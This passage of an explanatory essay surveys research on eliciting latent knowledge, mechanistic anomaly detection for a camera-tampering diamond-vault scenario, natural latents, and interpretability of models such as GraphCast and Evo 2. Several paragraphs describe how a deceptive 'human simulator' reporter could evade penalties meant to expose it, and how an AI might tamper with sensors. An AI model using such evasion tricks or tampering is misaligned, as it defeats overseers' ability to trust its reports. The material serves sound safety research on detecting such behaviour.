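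The builder could instead penalize the reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it uses. In a simulation that runs forward in time, the direct translator can answer as soon as the robber has left with the diamond, while the human simulator has to wait to find out whether the fake screen will rip. But suppose a careful robber rigs the camera perfectly and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter could use less of the computation by answering "safe" as soon as it found that either the diamond would be safe or people would think so.

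Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. The direct translator interprets the internal language of one predictor, so it gives gibberish with any other. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense when the predictor it is given doesn't match. The stored description makes the reporter longer, which would be a serious disadvantage if the predictor were complicated.

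A fine-grained simulation has very many parts that all follow the same short rules. Life's rules fit in three lines, so checking that a predictor is running Life adds almost nothing to the reporter's length, but the number of cells or atoms can still make the direct translator long and slow. A simple physics with very many atoms can therefore defeat all three penalties, on complexity, computation time and working with many predictors. The predictor's starting states also have to include people and cameras, which are not simple. Christiano and colleagues argue that this doesn't favor the direct translator, because both reporters describe the human part equally well and the direct translator still has to make up the difference elsewhere.

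They also consider comparing a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose an innocent-looking action often leads to tampering, but people don't know this. After the action, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, with no connection between the two. The human simulator reports what people would infer from the diamond looking safe so often. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so it reports each in about 25 per cent of cases and hardly ever both, although two unconnected events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. Anyone who compared enough answers could notice this discrepancy. But a bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide it, perhaps by using a model only twice the size of the human's model to find where people's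 predictions go wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest drew 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes the main families. One was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, a robber might raise the fake screen faster each time, until the whole movement fits between two frames. The human simulator would then switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator would keep answering "stolen". The penalty requires a measure of how close two of the predictor's states are, but if the predictor stores sentences, a change as small as adding "not" can reverse a fact. Another proposal would let the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the predictor. This suits Life, where a question about one place and time concerns a known patch of cells, but other predictors may not store a given kind of fact in any fixed place.

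### Explaining a coincidence

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room one minute to be there the next. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the simulated atoms stay where they are, while the human simulator's answers meet it because the program searches for a story that people would find consistent. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) developed this idea with an example small enough to calculate.

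Some scientists have two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 apart along a diagonal. At each tick, a sensor fires if its cell is live. Each fires on 0.1 per cent of ticks, so if they were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 ticks later on

0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001%

of ticks. In fact this happens on 0.01 per cent of ticks, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five cells.

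The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Suppose it fills a large grid at random with 10 per cent of the cells live, runs Life for 1,000 ticks, and outputs the values at A and B. The scientists then look for an argument, based on how the model works, that the paired firings should be common. Christiano calls this a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it assumes that events are independent until something shows that they are connected.

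The crudest version treats all cells as independent at every tick. If 10 per cent are live at the start, it predicts that about 5 per cent will be live after one tick, about 0.75 per cent after two, and almost none soon after. The later figures are far too low, because real boards keep some debris. This version also doesn't explain why A and B would fire together.

A better argument adds a chain of events. A glider's five cells happen to appear at the start, nothing gets in the glider's way, and the rules then carry it through A and, 100 ticks later, through B. Christiano puts the chance of the five cells appearing at about 0.004 per cent for each starting cell. This matches a simple calculation for the four phases of a glider heading in the right direction:

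4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00004 = 0.004%

(If the other 20 cells of the five-by-five template must also be dead, the figure falls to about 0.0005 per cent, still five times the rate expected by chance.) A glider that reaches A later must have started further back along the diagonal, so the chance for each starting cell is also roughly the rate of pairs per tick. The estimate is 40 times the rate expected by chance but less than half the observed rate. It leaves out gliders that form after the start and underestimates how often debris gets in the way.

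When the scientists see a new pair of firings, a program can check whether the steps in the argument occurred in that run of the model. If the five cells were there at the start and the path was clear, the argument covers the pair. Otherwise, the pair was a coincidence or had some other cause. Christiano explained on the Alignment Forum that the scientists never have to follow the argument, though they could. The search for an argument supplies the templates that somebody would have to provide for a hand-written detector. Nobody yet knows how to do this check for heuristic arguments in general.

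### Which firings count as a glider

A realistic argument would list several ways for the sensors to fire 100 ticks apart. One might involve an acorn, a seven-cell pattern that grows into a large, messy region and could conceivably set off both sensors. If the scientists accepted every item on the list, their glider detector would also detect acorns.

Christiano's solution is to accept any argument that explains most of the correlation, say 99.9 per cent. Suppose gliders account for 99.99 per cent and acorns for the rest. An argument that leaves out acorns is still accepted, but it doesn't cover a new pair of firings caused by an acorn. The method flags a new case as possibly not a glider if any accepted argument fails to cover it, so it flags the acorn. Ordinary coincidences don't cause trouble because they contribute nothing to the correlation.

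The method also flags some real gliders. Suppose a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, forms by chance and fires a glider through both sensors. The original argument doesn't apply, because it includes the glider's appearance at the start. The scientists wanted to detect gliders however they arose, but they may have no labelled examples involving guns, perhaps because guns appear only in worlds with AI systems that could also fool the labellers.

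To deal with this, Christiano suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. An argument must still explain the correlation in the training data, as well as why A fired in the new case and why B did. The method flags the case if some such argument explains each firing without explaining why they occurred together. With a gun, the argument has to include the glider passing through A. It also has to include the rule that a glider at A goes on to B when the path is clear, because explaining the training data requires that rule. Together these explain why the firings occurred together, so the method should accept the case. If two unrelated gliders set off the sensors, an argument can explain each firing without connecting them, so the method should flag the case. Christiano isn't sure that the idea works, partly because it is unclear what a correlation means in a single case.

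He expects these verdicts if it does work:

| What happened between A and B | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One glider passed through A and another through B | not a glider |
| A glider hit debris after A, and a new glider formed and headed for B | not a glider |
| A glider began to break up on one piece of debris and recovered on another | probably not a glider |
| A glider gun fired the glider | a glider |
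| Machinery cleared the debris out of the glider's way | a glider |

An argument can also exclude too much by splitting the training cases. For every new case, some fact X is true that was rarely true in training, such as cell 33004 being live. An argument that covers gliders only when X is false still explains nearly all the training data but not the new case, so the method would flag every new case. Christiano hopes to rule out such arguments by their structure. An argument that assumes X is false but never uses the assumption could still count as covering cases where X is true. Or the scientists could start with a single argument that doesn't mention X and consider only parts of it.

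The same reasoning applies to strawberries, whose shape, colour, seeds and flavour go together. In the training data, this is almost always because the berry came from a strawberry plant. If the latest-common-cause idea works, a strawberry that a robot picks from a field should count. An exact atomic copy doesn't count, since its properties go together only because of the copying machine. Christiano even excludes a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome.

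Christiano first thought that rejecting the atomic copy was a mistake, but later decided it was right. In his comparison, someone who asks an AI for transport wouldn't want it to kill them and build a perfect copy at the destination. A detector that reads only one low-level state can't tell the copy from the original. It is less obvious whether a diamond's owner would want the detector to reject a copy, since a perfect one would be just as hard and sell for just as much.

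### The usual reason

Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the method to the vault without defining a diamond. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond looks safe and is safe, then find an explanation within the predictor for why it looks safe. In an atomic simulation, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. When the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe under a new plan, a program checks whether this explanation still holds. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the program flags the plan.

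Explanations usually have several parts. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 training scenes the diamond looks safe because nobody tried to steal it, and in the other ten because a guard stopped the thief. The developers choose a margin, ε, larger than the largest share of scenes they think tampering could explain. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the scenes, and a new scene passes only if every plausibly good set explains it.

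If ε is 0.5 per cent, "nobody tried" explains too few scenes on its own, so every plausibly good set includes the guard. The program then passes a new scene with a guard and flags one with a fake screen. If ε is 2 per cent, "nobody tried" is enough, and the program flags both scenes. The margin ε must therefore be larger than the share of tampering and smaller than the share of the rarest reason that the developers want to allow.

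No choice of ε helps when the sensor readings are normal for a good reason that never appeared in training. If the training scenes contain no robberies and the AI then invents a clever way to stop one, the program may treat the defence as no less suspicious than tampering. Christiano again proposes two sensors, this time a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet day or after a clever defence, both readings are normal because the diamond is on the pedestal. A robber who takes it has to fake each reading separately.

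David Matolcsi (2025), who worked on the problem at the Alignment Research Center until January 2025, doubts in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that anyone can draw this line. In one of his examples, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond, the AI's own swarm shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off false alarms, but he admits that the disagreement may not mean much until someone has a working algorithm.

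He also describes a newer proposal, which relies on half-finished tampering leaving contradictory evidence. The test deletes half of the AI's actions and predicts the footage again. If the AI was defending the diamond, the cameras may show an empty pedestal, but they will all show the same thing. If it was tampering, one camera may show the diamond while another doesn't. An atomic simulation makes this test easy to state, since the actions are an input to F, though the number of subsets doubles with every action. The test could miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, because half of its actions might produce either the whole job or none of it. It could also flag an honest AI that protects the cameras from a robber, since half of its work would leave half of the cameras unprotected.

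### Progress on explanations

All these methods need somebody to find the explanation first. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi argues that some facts in a trained model have no explanation inside it. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. But if researchers accept too many facts as brute, they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining it. In a 2026 reply below the post, a researcher who had returned to the center wrote that the center now tries to explain everything in a purely computational system and allows brute facts only about data from outside. An atomic simulation with written rules and a specified set of starting states is purely computational in this sense.

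The center now concentrates on a narrower conjecture, the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the center's Jacob Hilton, presents it as the claim that researchers can use a system's structure to estimate anything they can estimate by running the system on random samples, and do so at least as well. The figures of 10, 5 and 0.75 per cent for live cells are crude estimates from structure, since they come from Life's rules without running any boards. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, reports that the center has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple neural networks with random weights.

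That account describes mechanistic anomaly detection as mostly "on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the author can't explain how it would work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has come back to lead the center, also reports little recent work on using the causes of regularities in training, because finding explanations is probably the harder part. Christiano gives the center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of finding out within a year.

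Others have tried simpler detectors on real models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) used models' internal features to flag cases that differed from the training environment. The detectors worked very well on some tasks but not all.

### Variables that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts have a counterpart in another agent's model. Suppose the two agents agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain the observations with different hidden variables. A variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

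- mediation: given L, X₁ and X₂ are independent;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines L, and so does X₂ alone.

If L meets both conditions, it is a function of any variable M that mediates between X₁ and X₂ in the other agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell show that the conditions are also necessary to guarantee this.

M determines L. Given the value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of L computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of L.

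This bears on de Blanc's question about what happens to a goal when the theory of physics changes. Someone with an old theory can't know which variables a new theory will contain. But a concept that is a natural latent over two parts of the world will have a counterpart in the new theory if the old theory predicts those parts correctly and the new theory's variables explain all the interactions between them.

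An atomic simulation easily meets the requirement on M. Let X₁ and X₂ be the pictures from two cameras at one moment. The low-level state s determines both pictures, so they are independent given s. Any natural latent over the two pictures is therefore a function of s. The state itself is not a natural latent, because nobody can recover the state of every atom in the room from one picture.

If a robber can fool a camera, the diamond's presence fails the redundancy condition, because the picture determines only whether the diamond seems to be there. A natural latent over the pictures could therefore be exactly what the human simulator reports. Christiano's sensors have a similar problem. Sensor A fires on 0.1 per cent of ticks and the pairs occur on 0.01 per cent, so B fires at the right time after only one in ten of A's firings, and A's reading alone doesn't determine whether a glider is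 on its way.

Choosing parts of the physical world, rather than parts of the camera images, works better. Two well-separated pieces of the diamond are an example. Either piece is enough to determine the orientation of the crystal lattice. Given that orientation and a few other facts, such as temperature, the remaining jiggling of the atoms in one piece is nearly independent of the jiggling in the other. The orientation is therefore roughly a natural latent, and a program could in principle look for such variables without a template for diamond. Somebody would still have to choose the pieces, and the theorem does not bound the computation needed for the translation.

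Wentworth and Lorell expect systems that predict some observations from others to often represent natural latents if only a limited amount of information can pass through some stage of the prediction. A fine-grained simulation has no such bottleneck, because it passes its entire state from each tick to the next. It therefore doesn't need a separate variable for the lattice's orientation, let alone for the diamond.

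## Whether trained predictors form high-level variables of their own

Training a network to track every atom would take far too much computation. A network that predicts the vault's footage has to use far fewer numbers, so it helps if each one summarizes many atoms. Given its shape and mass, a rigid stone's motion depends on only 12 numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and spin. These predict where the stone will appear on camera nearly as well as the coordinates of its 10²² atoms would. A network with limited computation therefore benefits greatly from having variables for the stone, and one that predicts well probably has something like them.

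If this is right, predictors that represent the world only as atoms should be rare, as Christiano and colleagues also expect. They add in a footnote that if one appeared, ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with gradient descent, and a suitable penalty could probably select the right translation.

But a variable can be useful to a learner without matching any human concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology, which never refer to what any individual person believes or wants. They worry more about messier mismatches. An AI's rules of thumb about how to think could be tangled up with its beliefs about the world, or it could reason from a "messy tapestry of correlations" with no levels. When they looked at large language models in 2021, they saw some structures they could recognise and a lot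 that they couldn't.

A system also may not have useful coarse variables. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on worlds much simpler than Life, each a row of 64 cells in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row 48 ticks ahead. Under rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly, because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the rows were effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving, and by the researchers' measure they absorbed a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, so a simple low-level rule doesn't guarantee that a limited learner will find structure it can use.

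### When a coarse rule exists

Two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched this family of worlds for coarse descriptions that predict as well as the fine one. Three neighbouring cells can be live or dead in eight ways, and a rule chooses the next value for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a function C to replace each block with a single symbol. The coarse description works if there is a coarse rule G such that, for every state s,

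C(F applied N times to s) = G(C(s))

Running the fine rule for N ticks and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the coarse rule once.

Rule 146 is a good example because it produces patterns that look random. A cell is live at the next tick if all three cells in its neighbourhood are live, or if the only live one is a neighbour. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of three and counted a block as live only if all three of its cells were. Three live cells in a row can come only from five in a row one tick earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore live after three ticks only if it and both neighbouring blocks are live now. This gives a simple coarse rule, rule 128, which predicts exactly how runs of live blocks shrink and leaves out all other detail.

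Some summaries leave out only details that never affect anything later. The summary of rule 146 instead leaves out details that can completely change the later row but never change the later summary. Facts about the diamond also seem to leave out details of this second kind. Moving one air molecule soon changes the paths of all the others, but the diamond stays on its pedestal.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, though some are useless. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so there is no general shortcut to its future. But the pattern 01010 can appear only in its starting row, so a coarse rule can perfectly predict whether a block is 01010 by answering no from the first step onwards. When they tried to keep more information about rule 110 using blocks of six, they could only reduce the 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols. They found no coarse description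 for the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and don't know whether none exists or whether they needed more computing power to find one.

A rule that has one coarse description often has several, each capturing different aspects of its behavior, so two learners could both predict well while using different variables. But *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) found that most ways of coarse-graining a cellular automaton capture its dynamics poorly, and proposed a measure that distinguishes gliders from blank patches of grid.

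The block counts in Christiano and colleagues' Life example don't meet Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition, because a boat and a glider can give the same counts now and different counts later. Predicting the counts without simulating the cells therefore requires an extra variable that differs between boats and gliders. A learner would have reason to acquire that variable, since some of its forecasts would be wrong without it.

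### Storms in a weather network

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, forecasts global weather. It takes values such as wind and temperature on a grid, for the present and six hours ago, and predicts the values six hours ahead. Its developers trained it on decades of past weather without labelling any storms. The atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules, while GraphCast represents it internally with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 mesh points.

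MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of directions in the activations, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. Theirs learned 4,096 features without labels, with at most 32 active at any point on the mesh. The researchers then looked for features that matched known kinds of weather.

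One feature was active mainly in tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette compared it with hand-labeled maps of cyclones from 2019 to 2021. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that are correct with the share of cyclone points that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement about where a storm's edge is, as it did with the detectors people run on weather simulations.

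They then multiplied the feature's activation by a fixed factor at every six-hour step of GraphCast's ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The larger the factor, the stronger the winds and the lower the pressure. Raising the activation by 50% produced a runaway storm that broke the laws of physics. With the other changes, which ranged from a 50% cut to a 10% increase, Ida kept roughly the same track and died out over land. For moderate changes, the winds around the eye also stayed in balance with the pressure. The other cyclones they tested responded the same way.

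The later layers therefore respond to this direction, which a probe alone could not have shown. But this is limited evidence for a high-level variable, because steering can also work in a program that has none. If you write a glider's five cells onto an empty part of a Life board, the forecast will contain a glider, although the program has no variable for one. GraphCast's feature is a better candidate because it can be read at a single mesh point, whereas you can't identify a glider from a single cell. But you can also learn a good deal about a storm from the wind and pressure at one point, and MacMillan and Ouellette consider the possibility that such a feature only measures how fast the air is spinning. They also leave open whether the realistic winds reflect the network's concept of a hurricane or its ability to repair a disturbed forecast.

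Two other features followed the area of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic through the year. This is closer to the diamond, since GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. However, MacMillan and Ouellette found only a correlation, and because sea ice varies with the season, a feature that tracked only the season would match it fairly well. When they trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, it also found features with yearly cycles, although most of its features responded to particular regions instead of weather. The evidence would be stronger if the features also followed the ice in years when there was unusually little of it for the season.

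A single autoencoder can also make a network look more neatly organized than it is. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In the main autoencoder, the best feature had a median F1 score of 0.51 for the storm's position, and the next best had 0.20. Across all five, the best feature's score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and its lead over the second was as small as 0.03. They calculated that the main autoencoder spread information about position over the equivalent of 18.5 features, and about the shape of the pressure field over 59.5. The features changed from one autoencoder to the next, but this overall pattern recurred.

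They also found that features from the earlier layers matched the cyclone's current position, while features from deeper layers matched its position six hours later. GraphCast seems to move the storm along as it computes, though this evidence is also correlational. Liu, Li and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Mathai and colleagues, which found GraphCast features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers.

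GraphCast starts from quantities such as temperature and pressure, which already summarise the behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules. Meteorologists chose these quantities because they are good for predicting the weather. Getting from them to cyclones is a much smaller step than getting from atoms to diamonds.

### Genes in a DNA network

A team led by the Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, which the model reads as a long text in four letters. The text doesn't mark where a gene begins or distinguish its exons, which the cell keeps in the gene's final message, from its introns, which the cell cuts out. These stretches have different letter patterns, so a network that can tell them apart should predict the letters better.

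*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features in Evo 2 for the boundaries between exons and introns, sites where proteins bind to DNA, and structural elements of proteins. In *interpreting evo 2*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes training autoencoders on one layer of the model and checking many of the features against biologists' annotations. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared such features with Evo 2's raw activations on human genomic annotations and found the features more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations.

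The features are less reliable as detectors. One of them responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested it on new genomes. In some it was active only at prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Although nobody trained the feature to find viruses, it averaged 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2 for that purpose.

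Evo 2 seems to have learned less about how DNA folds. In *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026), researchers deleted stretches of 5,000 letters at the boundaries between folded regions and had Evo 2 write replacements, giving it almost half a million letters on either side. On a measure of how well a boundary separates the regions, the replacements had a median score of 0.407, compared with 0.587 for the natural DNA. Only four of the ten replacements contained the short binding sequence for CTCF, a protein that helps form these boundaries.

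Researchers have shown much less about whether Evo 2 uses its features. Goodfire described its experiments on steering them as preliminary. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes its selected features as candidate associations, because the same data were used to select and display them. The same gap exists in physics. In *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model*, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini (2026) report finding many physical concepts in a network trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino telescope. They note that it is largely unknown whether tasks built on such networks use the networks' internal representations.

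### Board games and orbits

Othello provided the best-known early evidence that a predictor can build a model of a world it never sees. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Probes could recover the board from the network's activations, and editing this internal board changed the moves it predicted. Nanda and colleagues then found that probes gave different results if they labelled discs as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white. In 2024, another group described such a network's computations as a bag of heuristics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how Othello networks use the board when they learn something new. They briefly trained networks on random yes-or-no answers that depended only on the board, then checked whether each network gave the same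 answer for different lists of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, and one with no earlier training scored 0.708.

They also trained networks to output the board itself. These boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on a mistaken board were frequently identical to those on the true one. The networks had kept enough of the board to find a legal move but had lost some of the other detail.

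A fine-grained simulation of the vault tracks every atom, so it preserves the difference between a diamond and a fake even if that difference never affects the camera footage. Training doesn't reward a predictor for computing a difference that never affects its predictions. If the robbers connect the camera to a perfect simulation of a quiet room, a trained predictor could forecast the footage correctly without computing what happens to the diamond. A reporter would then have no information about the diamond to translate.

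Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary orbits, generated from Newton's laws, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's law.

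Its predictions for our solar system were poor. To see what law it was following, they trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on a single planet's mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true masses and positions.

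In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) think the way the network received its data was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate words, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, since the best linear readout of a planet's coordinates from the network's representations of the bins had an R² of about 0.86.

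Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added, and varied how many past positions each could see. Then they used linear probes to look for two sets of variables. One was the force on the planet, which Newton would use to calculate the next step. The other described the ellipse of the whole orbit, as Kepler would have done. The R² values were approximately:

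| Past positions the network can see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The data are simple, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so two successive positions are in principle enough to calculate both the force and the ellipse. Both networks therefore have the information, but they differ in which variables are easier to read. The network with the longer view made more accurate long-range predictions. Its variables were also higher-level, since an ellipse describes an entire orbit and a force describes one moment. This fits the argument from limited computation rather well, but the probe results don't show that either network uses the variables that are easiest to read to make its predictions.

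Accurate predictions show that a network has enough information to make them, but they are poor evidence about which variables it uses, even in a case as simple as one planet orbiting the sun. So a trained predictor that correctly forecasts the ripped screen in the vault may have no variable for "screen", let alone one for "tampering".

### Whether knowledge has to be a feature

All these searches look for explicitly represented knowledge. In Dennett's chess story, the program tends to bring its queen out early, although no part of the program explicitly represents that tendency. If much of what a network knows is like this, a list of features will leave it out, however good the autoencoder is.

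Lewis Smith raised this worry in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent some features of their input as directions in their activations, and Smith thinks there is now plenty of evidence for this. The strong claim is that such directions account for essentially everything a network does. Smith considers this much more speculative, because finding many directions doesn't show that there is nothing else to find.

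The studies of GraphCast and Evo 2 need only the weak version. The strong version also has the advantage that evidence could refute it. The comment thread *Aren't the MLPs in a transformer straightforward examples of this?* defines a feature as a direction with a specific function in the network. Any mechanism that clearly plays a role in the network but is hard to describe in terms of such directions would count against the hypothesis. According to the thread, there is also a risk that people could protect the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer.

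*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) proposes a specific alternative to straight directions, an autoencoder that learns a curve for each feature. It argues that straight directions suit the weather poorly because a tropical cyclone involves thresholds and effects that level off. The autoencoder may find storms that the usual method misses, but as with more powerful probes, it is harder to tell how much of a feature it computed itself rather than found in the predictor.

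The worry about tacit knowledge applies more to general know-how, such as how diamonds fall, than to facts about a particular scene, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. A network can hold general know-how in its weights without representing it anywhere else. But the diamond's location changes from scene to scene, so if the forecast depends on it, something in the activations has to change too, and it makes sense to look for it there. That information may be spread over dozens of features, like the pressure field of a cyclone, or over 10²² coordinates, as in the atomic simulation. In both cases, a search for a single diamond feature would fail even though the activations contain the answer.
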